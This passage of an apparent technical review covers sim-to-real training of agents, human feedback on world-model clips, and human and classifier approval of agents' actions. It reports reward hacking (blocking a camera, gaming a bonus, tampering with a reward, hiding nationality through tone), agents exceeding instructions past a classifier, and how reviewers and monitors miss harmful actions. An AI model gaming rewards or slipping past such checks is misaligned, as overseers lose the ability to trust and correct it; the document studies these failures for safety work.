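Calling a commercial model for every reply also costs money. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller simulator, the Generalist Tool Model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They had a language model write descriptions of tools in fields from finance to medicine and added two existing collections, for more than 20,000 tools in total. A language model then wrote sample calls and replies. The software kept a sample only if its format was right, its values didn't contradict each other and the reply made sense for the call. For longer conversations, the software grouped related tools so that later calls depended on earlier replies.

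Ren and colleagues report that the finished model is much faster than real tools, produces output of comparable quality, and can imitate tools absent from its training. But it was trained mostly on a language model's predictions of what tools would return, rather than on recordings of real tools. It is good enough for teaching an agent to write a valid call and use the reply, but poor for teaching it when to distrust a reply. The errors in the model's training data all result from bad calls, such as a missing value or a word where the tool requires a number, so an agent that always wrote correct calls would have little reason to expect an error.

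### How accurately a language model predicts a tool

A simulator of this kind is a world model whose states are text. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can serve as such simulators. They recorded GPT-4o's successful and failed attempts at tasks, 40,000 in ALFWorld and 70,000 in WebShop. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next reply from the interaction so far. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

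| | Household game | Shopping site |
|---|---|---|
| Next reply exactly right, Qwen | 99.87% | 79.05% |
| Next reply exactly right, Llama | 99.71% | 77.24% |
| Consistency over whole tasks, Qwen | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Consistency over whole tasks, Llama | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning was essential, since the best model without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples in its prompt, got only 77 per cent of the household replies right. The game is also unusually easy to predict, because its rules are fixed and the simulator received a full description of the house at the start, whereas the agent has to look around.

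As in robot simulators, small errors add up over a long task. If errors are independent, a simulator that gets 99.87 per cent of replies right has about a 96 per cent chance of getting 30 in a row right. With 79 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting five in a row right is 31 per cent. Many errors are harmless, though, such as a wrong product in a list that the agent would have skipped anyway.

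The consistency figures take this into account. An agent first does a task inside the world model, and the software then replays the same actions in the original program. The consistency ratio is

success rate on replay / success rate when the agent works in the original program

GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4 per cent of shopping tasks in the original program. When it worked in the Qwen simulator and its actions were then replayed in the original, they succeeded in 16.5 per cent of tasks, a ratio of 0.56 to the first rate. Averaged over seven agents, this ratio for the shop was 0.67 with one simulator and 0.76 with the other.

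A simulator can be inaccurate even when the ratio is near 1. With the Llama simulator, GPT-4-turbo had a ratio of 1.01, yet its success rate fell from 25 per cent in simulation to 18 per cent on replay. The ratio was high only because the agent did about as badly in the original program. A team should therefore also compare the simulated and replayed success rates, because the difference between them is a closer measure of the sim-to-real gap.

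The simulator worked less well for weak agents than for strong ones because weak agents did things that GPT-4o had rarely done in the recordings. In a game about science experiments, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the simulator had learned only from GPT-4o. It rose to 0.81 when the same number of recordings came from four agents, although the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Dai and colleagues saw a similar benefit from varied recordings with their walking robot.

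### What real search results added

The shop was hard to simulate mainly because of its search results. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the simulation from real search results instead of invented ones, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this test only for GPT-4o, so other agents might improve less.

The result makes sense if the simulator needs both to predict how the shop works, for example that clicking on a product opens its page, and to have information about what the shop sells. A model can learn the first quite well from recordings because the rules are the same for every product. But a language model can't work out from general knowledge which blue raincoats a particular shop has in size 12, or what they cost. Real observations supplied that information, so the world model only had to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. A camera that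 supplies the position of a box does the same for a robot's simulator.

A sensible design for software tools is to use real data for lookups and simulate any changes. For example, a shopping agent can search a shop's real catalogue but buy from a simulated copy, so that its practice purchases don't harm the shop. Saving search results for reuse would reduce waiting time and fees. Customer records need more care, because even a lookup that changes nothing exposes private data to the training system.

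Fresh data at the start isn't enough to keep a long simulation accurate. If the agent searches again halfway through, the simulator needs new real results, or it goes back to inventing products. The "real" site in this experiment was WebShop, whose catalogue doesn't change, whereas in an actual shop someone else may buy the last raincoat between the search and the purchase. Search results also don't show how often the payment service fails.

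### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

Many tools are useful only in conversation with a person, so training also needs simulated customers, usually played by a language model. The model receives the customer's preferences and an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and writes messages to the agent.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people. In the study, 451 participants played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task, and 31 language models played the same role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent of those with simulated customers. The higher figure is the best of 31 results, so luck probably inflated it somewhat, but the agent succeeded more often with most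 of the general-purpose models than with people.

This may be because GPT-4o wrote differently from people when it played the customer. Only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. They were also less likely than people to accuse the agent of anything when a conversation went badly. An agent trained with them would get little practice at asking for missing details or calming an upset customer.

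Making the simulated customers more realistic is difficult. When the team rewrote one model's instructions so that it would imitate habits they had observed in people, some habits became more realistic, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people didn't solve the problem either, because the agent succeeded less often with them than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

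The study also casts doubt on the automatic reward. Participants judged 71 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because the software can reject a valid solution that its designers didn't foresee, and a customer who can't see the database may believe a false assurance that the refund is on its way. A team should look at both the reward and the participants' judgments before using either as a training signal.

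These participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, and customers who have actually lost money may be less patient. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks, as SureSim does with simulated and real robots.

### Requests in another language

Practice in English can hide an agent's weakness in other languages. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* reports that GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent when the requests were in Chinese instead of English. The figure comes from an experiment in *Lost in Execution*, by Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026). They used GPT-5 to translate single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and people checked the translations. The tools stayed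 in English.

The models usually understood the request and chose the right tool, but then copied a value into the tool call in the customer's language. For example, a model asked in Chinese for the weather in New York might call the weather tool with the city's Chinese name. GPT-5 made fewer such errors when Luo and colleagues left those values in English and translated only the rest of the sentence. Qwen3-Next-80B had a lower error rate than GPT-5 in English, at 5.5 per cent, but its rate was 46.5 per cent in Chinese.

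The test probably overstates the problem for some tools, because it requires an exact match and a real weather service may well accept a city's Chinese name. The error rates are more realistic for an order database that stores every city in English. Translating the request or the call reduced the errors but didn't restore performance to the English level. Training seems more promising. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on correct examples substantially improved the choice of language, while reinforcement learning added comparatively little.

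### A refund tool that never fails

Simulated tools also tend to work every time. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 22 kinds of disturbance, grouped into the same four error channels as for robots. Typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Failures such as timeouts, overloaded servers and garbled replies reduced it by about 30 per cent, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed reduced it by about 40 per cent. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) likewise found that disturbed tool output reduced performance the most in the seven models tested.

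Training can go wrong if, for example, a refund agent practises on a simulated tool that always pays at once and replies "refund completed". The agent learns to call the tool and then tell the customer that the money is coming. Suppose that in the real company it handles 10,000 refunds of €40 a month, and 2 per cent of the calls time out. The agent sees the same message in all 200 of those cases, but in half of them the payment went through and only the reply was lost, while in the rest no payment was made.

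| Response to a timeout | 100 refunds that went through | 100 refunds that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that it worked | Correct | The customer waits for money that isn't coming |
| Try again at once | The company pays twice | Correct |
| Look up the payment, then try again if necessary | Correct | Correct |

No call times out in the simulator, so all three policies behave identically there and score 100 per cent, and training does not favour the third. In reality, the first two each handle 99 per cent of refunds correctly. The sim-to-real gap is only one percentage point, but depending on the policy, it means either 100 misinformed customers a month or €4,000 in double payments.

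Standard robustness tests could make this worse. AgentRobustBench returns an error on the first call and gives full marks to an agent that retries with the correct tool. Retrying is right when a search fails, but an agent that learned to repeat every failed call would pay some customers twice.

The simple tool leaves out more than timeouts. A refund for two items can fail after the service has paid for only the first. Each payment may carry a fee that the reward ignores. A colleague on the phone may refund the same order while the agent is still chatting with the customer, making the agent's lookup from a minute ago out of date. The simulated database also resets after each attempt, whereas a real company may never recover money sent to a fraudster and can't take back a wrong message that a customer has read.

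To fix the tool, a programmer has to record whether the money moved separately from the reply the agent received. A working copy of the tool is better for this than a language model, which might respond partway through a conversation as if no payment had been made. The reward should depend on the payment ledger as well as on whether the order is marked as refunded, with a penalty for paying twice. The programmer can also give each refund a unique reference, as many payment services allow, so that the service ignores a repeated request.

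The company's own logs can supply realistic rates for timeouts, delays and partial failures, just as recordings of a robot can be used to estimate its friction. At the real rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 practice refunds would include only about 20 timeouts, so it makes sense to train with more and then test at the real rate. Training on some kinds of disturbance can also help with others. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions but no failed calls, and it still recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy it had lost when calls failed. Most of the loss remained, which is a good reason to include failed calls in training too.

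## Using human judgement of simulated behaviour to train the agent

A programmer can penalise double refunds because the payment ledger records them. A rule for driving considerately or handling a glass with care is much harder to write, but most people recognise carelessness when they see it, so a person can rate simulated behaviour instead. The software then fits a reward model, a network that predicts how the person would rate other behaviour. The agent can use these predictions to learn what is dangerous before it controls anything real.

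### Asking about behaviour the agent hasn't shown

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed this idea into a method called ReQueST. It is meant for teams that have no simulator, no formula for the reward and no list of dangerous situations, but can ask someone who recognises danger. It has five steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings from the real environment. The team used random actions for this, but suggests safe demonstrations as an alternative.
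2. Search the world model for short stretches of behaviour that would be informative to ask about.
3. Have a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Fit the reward model to all the labels so far, and return to the second step until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Let the agent act by planning. The software tries out sequences of actions in the world model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the beginning of it and plans again.

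The reward model in the experiments consists of four networks that each estimate the probabilities of the three labels. The software averages the estimates and converts them into points. In one task, a good step is worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that is 80 per cent likely to be good, 10 per cent neutral and 10 per cent unsafe therefore scores 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the agent would choose a neutral step instead.

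It would be simpler to ask only about what the agent actually does. But an agent that never goes near a cliff produces no clips of cliffs, so the reward model's predictions there are guesses. These guesses start to matter when somebody puts the agent down in a new place. ReQueST therefore searches for four kinds of clip, which looked like this in a driving game:

| The search looks for | What the clip showed | Reason to ask |
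|---|---|---|
| The highest predicted reward | The car following the road and taking a bend | To find behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| The lowest predicted reward | The car leaving the road as fast as it could | To collect examples of danger |
| The most disagreement between the networks | The car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down | To settle unclear cases |
| The greatest difference from earlier clips | The car standing still | To cover behaviour that has no labels yet |

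Disagreement between the networks differs from an uncertain average. If all four networks put the chance of danger at 50 per cent, they agree, and the case may be ambiguous. If two estimate 90 per cent and two estimate 10, the average is the same, but at least two are badly wrong, and training on a label will probably correct them.

Labelling the clips with the highest predicted reward directly guards against an agent that exploits errors in the reward model. In a navigation task, the starting data showed neutral positions near the agent's starting corner and good ones further up and to the right, at the goal. The reward model wrongly extended this pattern past the goal, so the first clips chosen for high predicted reward showed the agent in the far corner. Labelling them neutral removed the error before any agent could act on it.

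A search like this can also produce nonsense that nobody could label. ReQueST therefore chooses the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures one of the four qualities in the table and p is the probability that the world model gives to the behaviour. A larger λ makes the clips more realistic but less unusual. The driving game worked best when the clips had to follow the world model exactly, while the navigation task needed λ to be zero.

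### Results with simulated users

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It trained from a corner far from the trap and was tested from the opposite corner, close to it. The comparison methods could collect human judgements only about places that the agent visited in training. Those places did not include the trap, and the methods' agents failed in 75 per cent of tests. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

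The task suited ReQueST, however, because Reddy and colleagues wrote this world model by hand instead of learning it, and a query could put the agent anywhere on the map, including in the trap. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes worse.

The driving game is better evidence because the world model had to learn from images, and ReQueST outperformed the other methods there too. Leaving out the clips with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road in the remaining clips. But a program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, so the experiment didn't test the mistakes people make when they are tired or misread a blurred image.

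### People as judges in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced that program with people. Their "real" environment was still software, a 3D arena shown from the agent's first-person view. Two apples lay in the open and a third lay behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

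Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall, which produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. The world model then took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors. Rating its clips took far less human time, with eight hours spent on 500 clips of random behaviour and two hours on 200 clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it got too close to the edge.

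The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent moving at random. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording.

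Another version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. An ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. In ReQueST, the contractors gave the lowest rating to getting too close to a block. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although its agent still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

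In the world model, apples flickered in and out of existence, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. When contractors used three labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. Planning a 15-second attempt took about 15 minutes, with 50 computers sharing the work.

The curves created another problem, because an agent could collect reward by standing next to an apple without eating it. The programmers therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose above a threshold and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. This handwritten rule brought back the kind of exploitation that the human ratings were supposed to prevent. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to collect the bonus, and then looked back so it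 could do the same again.

The most serious weakness is in how Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings. Ideally, they would have tested each agent inside the world model, but it wasn't accurate enough to simulate whole attempts. The reward model's errors on held-back ratings didn't predict the agent's performance well either, so the team chose the settings by trying the agents in the actual arena. With a dangerous machine, those trials would carry some of the risk that the method is meant to avoid.

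### Later versions and current world models

MoP-RL, described in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), generates pairs of clips in a learned world model, and an evaluator picks the better clip in each pair. The paper leaves a study with real users to future work. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), many studies simulate human feedback, perhaps because it is difficult to collect.

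Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) did use real people in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that ReQueST's search is slow and keeps the person waiting between rounds. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the world model for a few minutes and deliberately makes dangerous mistakes. The software cuts these drives into clips. The person then chooses between pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

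If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

and training moves P towards the person's answer. In one suggested setting, an ordinary preference for the first clip counts as 0.75, which the reward model matches when R₁ is about 1.1 points higher than R₂. A preference for safety reasons counts as 1. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, and the agent should give up more progress to stay safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem, but the argument shows only that training puts more pressure on the safety answers. It doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will be safe.

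The simplest version also treats two unsafe clips as equal, so it can't learn that hitting another car is worse than touching the grass. A fuller version ranks the reasons a clip is unsafe by severity. In tests on a driving game, some with potholes and other cars, letting people drive to generate clips took significantly less computing than other methods. Giving safety reasons could make the car significantly safer, though it sometimes performed worse.

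DROPJ uses a deliberately simple world model with the same basic design that Ha and Schmidhuber used for Doom in 2018. Newer systems already contain the main parts of this approach, but in separate projects. Wang and colleagues recorded demonstrations inside 3D World Simulator, and people judged the generated videos in the Gemini Robotics Team's tests. Combining the two would let people rate much clearer clips of real robots. But clearer pictures could also make physical errors harder to notice, because viewers can at least tell that something is wrong when an apple is blurred.

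### Blocking dangerous actions during training

A person can also supervise the agent while it practises in the real environment. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with three Atari games, defining certain events as catastrophes. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A network called the Blocker then learned to copy these decisions and took over from the person.

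In two of the games the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In the third, Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version had worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger, and score more points by repeating the level. An agent that was penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked kept returning to them, in at least one game because it forgot how bad they were.

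The human time needed is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per frame, ρ is the number of frames watched for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For the game Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

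Simulation can reduce ρ because software can search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. If every other example were dangerous, a person could find 120 dangerous ones in just over three minutes at the same speed, although a clip takes longer to judge than a frame. The advantage of blocking is that the guard sees the real environment, so it doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) continues this line of work on real robots. A learned program decides when to take over from the policy and what to do instead, with a person as backup.

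### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Because ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards, an agent can learn long plans that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. Each step earns only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. Future rewards don't count, as if the discount factor γ were zero.

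In one test, an agent on a grid had to push a box into a hole, and the attempt was supposed to end when a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained to plan far ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and no approval. However, an agent trained with MONA may never learn an excellent plan if the overseer can't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems.

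Simulating what each step leads to before approving it can reward unwanted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues tried an automatic version of this with a language model that had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. A second, frozen model then made the loan decision, and its score served as approval for the summary. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which improved the score.

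No person judged those rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show that a human overseer would have missed the trick. But ReQueST's agent also plans for simulated outcomes, so it has an incentive to find similar tricks. Asking a person about the clips with the highest predicted reward catches some of these, if the person can see what is wrong.

### What the person can't see

A person watching a clip of simulated behaviour often can't tell whether the behaviour is good. A gripper holding a glass looks much the same whether its fingers press with 5 newtons or 15. A physics engine can display the force next to the picture, but a world model that predicts only images can't. The person will also approve an unsafe jump if the simulator wrongly shows the agent landing safely.

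The rating instructions can add to the problem. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a zero when a clip became too blurred to understand. This sensibly avoids guessing, but it makes a simulator breakdown look harmless, so a planner will choose actions that lead to one over actions with a visible risk. A separate "can't tell" answer, with a penalty like the one Dai and colleagues used for uncertain predictions, would be safer.

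People can also look for errors themselves. Rahtz and colleagues used the keyboard to move around inside their world model, for example to see what happened if the agent backed off the edge. When an agent failed, they restarted the simulation from that moment and tried other actions. This helps people find mistakes in what the simulator shows, but it can't reveal a danger that is missing from both the recordings and the person's own experience.

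### Collecting data about danger safely

The world model needs examples of danger to learn from. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. Reddy and colleagues point out that a team can reuse the same world model for many tasks, so any accidents used to train it need to happen only once.

In their arena, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new ratings, and the final agent was about as safe as before. This worked because there was a warning zone near the edge, where contractors could give bad ratings before a fall. A robot carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor has no such zone, since the cup is safe until the grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops with plastic cups, but the world model would have to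 predict that porcelain breaks without any recordings of it breaking.

A physics engine can simulate falls without recordings of them, and Reddy and colleagues note that their search could be adapted to such simulators. If a robot already has a digital twin built on a physics engine, it makes sense to generate the clips in the twin.

### The cost of labels

Ratings took 10 hours of human work in the 3D arena, compared with 160 for the recordings. The agent stopped improving after about 250 rated clips, so better clips would probably have helped more than additional ratings. This may not hold for harder tasks. For example, Reddy and colleagues doubt that a person could meaningfully rate the long-term management of a public transport system, however many clips they watched.

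Updating the simulator can also make some ratings invalid. After somebody corrects the tyre friction, "This speed is fine for the bend" may become false, but "The car is on the grass" is still a bad result, so the team can keep that label and let the planner work out which actions now lead there. Ratings should therefore describe the situation reached wherever possible, and the team should ask for new ratings of actions whose simulated results have changed.

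## Approving simulated actions before they are carried out

Ratings of simulated behaviour shape what an agent learns. A person or a program can also judge one particular plan just before a real machine carries it out. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action or a series of actions.
2. The simulator runs the proposal from the latest estimate of the real situation. This run is the preview.
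3. A person or an automatic check accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. The real system carries out the accepted plan.
5. The software compares what the sensors record with what the preview predicted.

### How one laboratory checks its agent's programs

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a version of this procedure at Duke University, where physicists trap charged atoms and molecules and control them with lasers. An agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes the programs that run the experiments but has no direct connection to the equipment. A filter first searches each program for forbidden commands, then runs it in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator lists every operation the program would perform, such as setting a voltage, and the filter compares each value with the limits operators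 have set for that device.

If every value is within its limits, the filter issues a token that permits this exact program to run once. Otherwise, it blocks the program. It also blocks the program and refers it to a person if the simulator is unavailable or the program uses a device with no set limits. A person must also authorise any operation that could irreversibly damage the hardware. The team keeps the most hazardous equipment out of the agent's control. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen supply, and the oven that produces the atoms has no link to the agent.

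The preview covers only the equipment's settings. It doesn't calculate how the lasers affect the atoms, so a harmless but useless experiment will pass. The simulated light detector always reports zero photons, so the preview never reaches instructions that run only after a photon is detected, such as raising a voltage. Checking every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since 20 measurements with two outcomes each allow more than a million paths. The filter therefore rejects programs in which it recognises a branch that depends on a measurement, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss some.

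Checking that an action went as previewed requires a sensor that doesn't depend on the commands. The digital twin of a liquid-handling robot in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) copies the commands sent to the robot, so it would show the carriage in the right place even if the real one had jammed. A webcam records the carriage's true position. If that position differs from the twin's, the software should stop the robot and suspend any other approvals that relied on the same prediction.

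### Which plans need a person

Automatic checks, such as the Belfast arm's collision test, work well for geometry or for values with clear limits. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) describes a similar rule for a metal-polishing robot, whose operator can program a position only if the twin detects no collision there. Checking end positions doesn't rule out a collision on the way between them, so the preview should also cover the path.

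Four kinds of plan should go to a person:

| Reason to ask | Example | How software can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action | Using up a patient's only blood sample | A list of such actions, written in advance |
| Someone is within reach | An arm passing a technician's hands | A sensor that detects people |
| Nobody has tested the conditions | A load heavier than any in the real trials | A comparison with the range of those trials |
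| The simulator is uncertain | A glass that slips in 12 of 100 previews | The spread of outcomes across previews |

The last two reasons overlap, but a team needs both tests. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University told Lab Manager that machine-learning systems tend to fail in new situations. In those situations, the previews may still agree with one another because they share the simulator's errors. A comparison with past trials can catch these errors because it doesn't depend on the simulator's estimate of its own reliability.

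Approval does little to protect people near the arm. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in the ten seconds a reviewer might take to decide, so the scene the reviewer approved may no longer exist. The arm also needs a sensor that stops it when a person comes close, even if a reviewer has approved the action.

### What the reviewer should see

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a display that animates the robot's next movement as a transparent figure over the current scene. An arm can appear blue if the movement is feasible and red if it isn't. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where a fall could end a team's run, operators inspected motions this way before the robot made them.

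An animation shows one outcome, and it looks equally convincing whether the simulator is right or wrong. The reviewer also needs to know how uncertain the prediction is, how old the data is and what else the robot could do. For an arm that has to move a flask across a bench, the screen might show:

- **Predicted outcome:** the flask reaches the stand in four seconds.
- **Uncertainty:** the arm touches a rack in 3 of 100 previews, and the reviewer can replay those three.
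- **Age of the data:** the camera image is 0.4 seconds old, but the last friction measurement is 12 days old.
- **Alternatives:** a longer route takes seven seconds and touches nothing in 100 previews, and the arm can also wait.

The alternative makes this decision easy. Without it, the reviewer would have to judge whether a 3 per cent risk is acceptable, and would probably approve the action if the only other choice were to abandon the task. The display should also list what the simulator leaves out, such as liquid sloshing in the flask.

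*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on agents that operate instruments, also argues that a reviewer must have time to evaluate the evidence and must actually be able to refuse. A technician will soon learn to approve actions if they have to explain every refusal to a manager but never have to explain an approval.

### A hypothetical example with 1,000 plans

The following numbers are invented. An agent proposes 1,000 plans, 10 of which would do harm. The simulator shows the harm in 8 of them but, because of errors in its physics, shows the other 2 as harmless. A reviewer catches 90 per cent of the visible 8, so the average number of harmful plans that go ahead is

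8 × (1 − 0.9) + 2 = 2.8

| Reviewer and simulator | Visible harm that the reviewer misses | Harm that the simulator hides | Harmful plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 90%, simulator hides 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Reviewer catches 100%, simulator hides 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reviewer catches 90%, simulator hides 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

Correcting the simulator error behind one of the hidden plans helps slightly more than making the reviewer perfect. A reviewer can't detect problems that the simulator leaves out, and neither can a second reviewer who watches the same previews. Someone with information from elsewhere might, such as a technician who knows that somebody waxed the floor this morning.

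Rejecting plans can also make the ones that pass more dangerous. A reviewer can reject a plan only for harm that the simulator shows, so an agent that keeps revising a plan until it is approved may end up with one whose harm the simulator doesn't show. The risk grows if the team also trains the agent on the rejections.

### How well people approve

The example assumes an attentive reviewer, but people are prone to automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it properly) and approval fatigue (losing attention after many similar requests). They can also make the opposite error of giving a machine's output too little weight, as when engineers discounted Crater's prediction before the loss of Columbia.

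Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. High approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer in the example would approve 992 of the 1,000 plans, or 99.2 per cent. The important measure is how many of the harmful requests people stop.

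Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused if the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent if it came after 50 or more other requests. An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

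The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the reviewer in the example caught visible harm at the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent, on average 8.9 of the 10 harmful plans would go ahead.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't destroy their own files. People are probably more careful when their own work is at risk or a robot arm is in the same room. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain the low rate at the start, which could be due to automation bias or a lack of interest in somebody else's code. To tell these two apart, a study would need a second group to judge the same commands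 without knowing that an agent had proposed them.

A robotics team can test its reviewers by adding plans with known faults to their queue and blocking the robot from carrying them out. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted plans has a measured detection rate of 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. This is much better than assuming that the reviewer is paying attention, though it tests only whether the reviewer catches harm that a preview can show.

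### Fewer requests, and what they cost

If attention is scarce, it makes sense to save it for the plans that need it. Suppose that in the same example an automatic check lets 950 plans through and sends 50 to a person, including 7 of the 8 with visible harm. At 20 seconds per plan, reviewing all 1,000 would take about five and a half hours. In the same time, the reviewer could spend almost seven minutes on each of the 50. If this raises the share caught to 95 per cent, the number of harmful plans carried out is

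1 missed by the check + 7 × 0.05 missed by the reviewer + 2 hidden = 3.35

That is worse than the 2.8 from a reviewer who stays 90 per cent reliable through all 1,000 plans, but far better than 8.9. The break-even point is a reviewer who catches about 83 per cent of visible dangers, so a team should reduce the number of requests unless its reviewers catch more than that all day.

Some evidence suggests that people examine larger decisions more closely. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves all approvals for his own coding to the classifier but reviews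 by hand when the agent's work affects other teams.

The argument against sending people fewer approval requests is that the automatic check misses some actions it should block. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version of its classifier let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

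A simulator-based check will also pass any plan whose harm the simulator does not show. Auditing a random sample of the passed plans is of limited help. In the example, only one of the 950 unreviewed plans has visible harm, and a sample of 50 would include it about one time in 20. Comparing real outcomes with previews is more useful because it can also reveal hidden errors, though only after the machine has acted.

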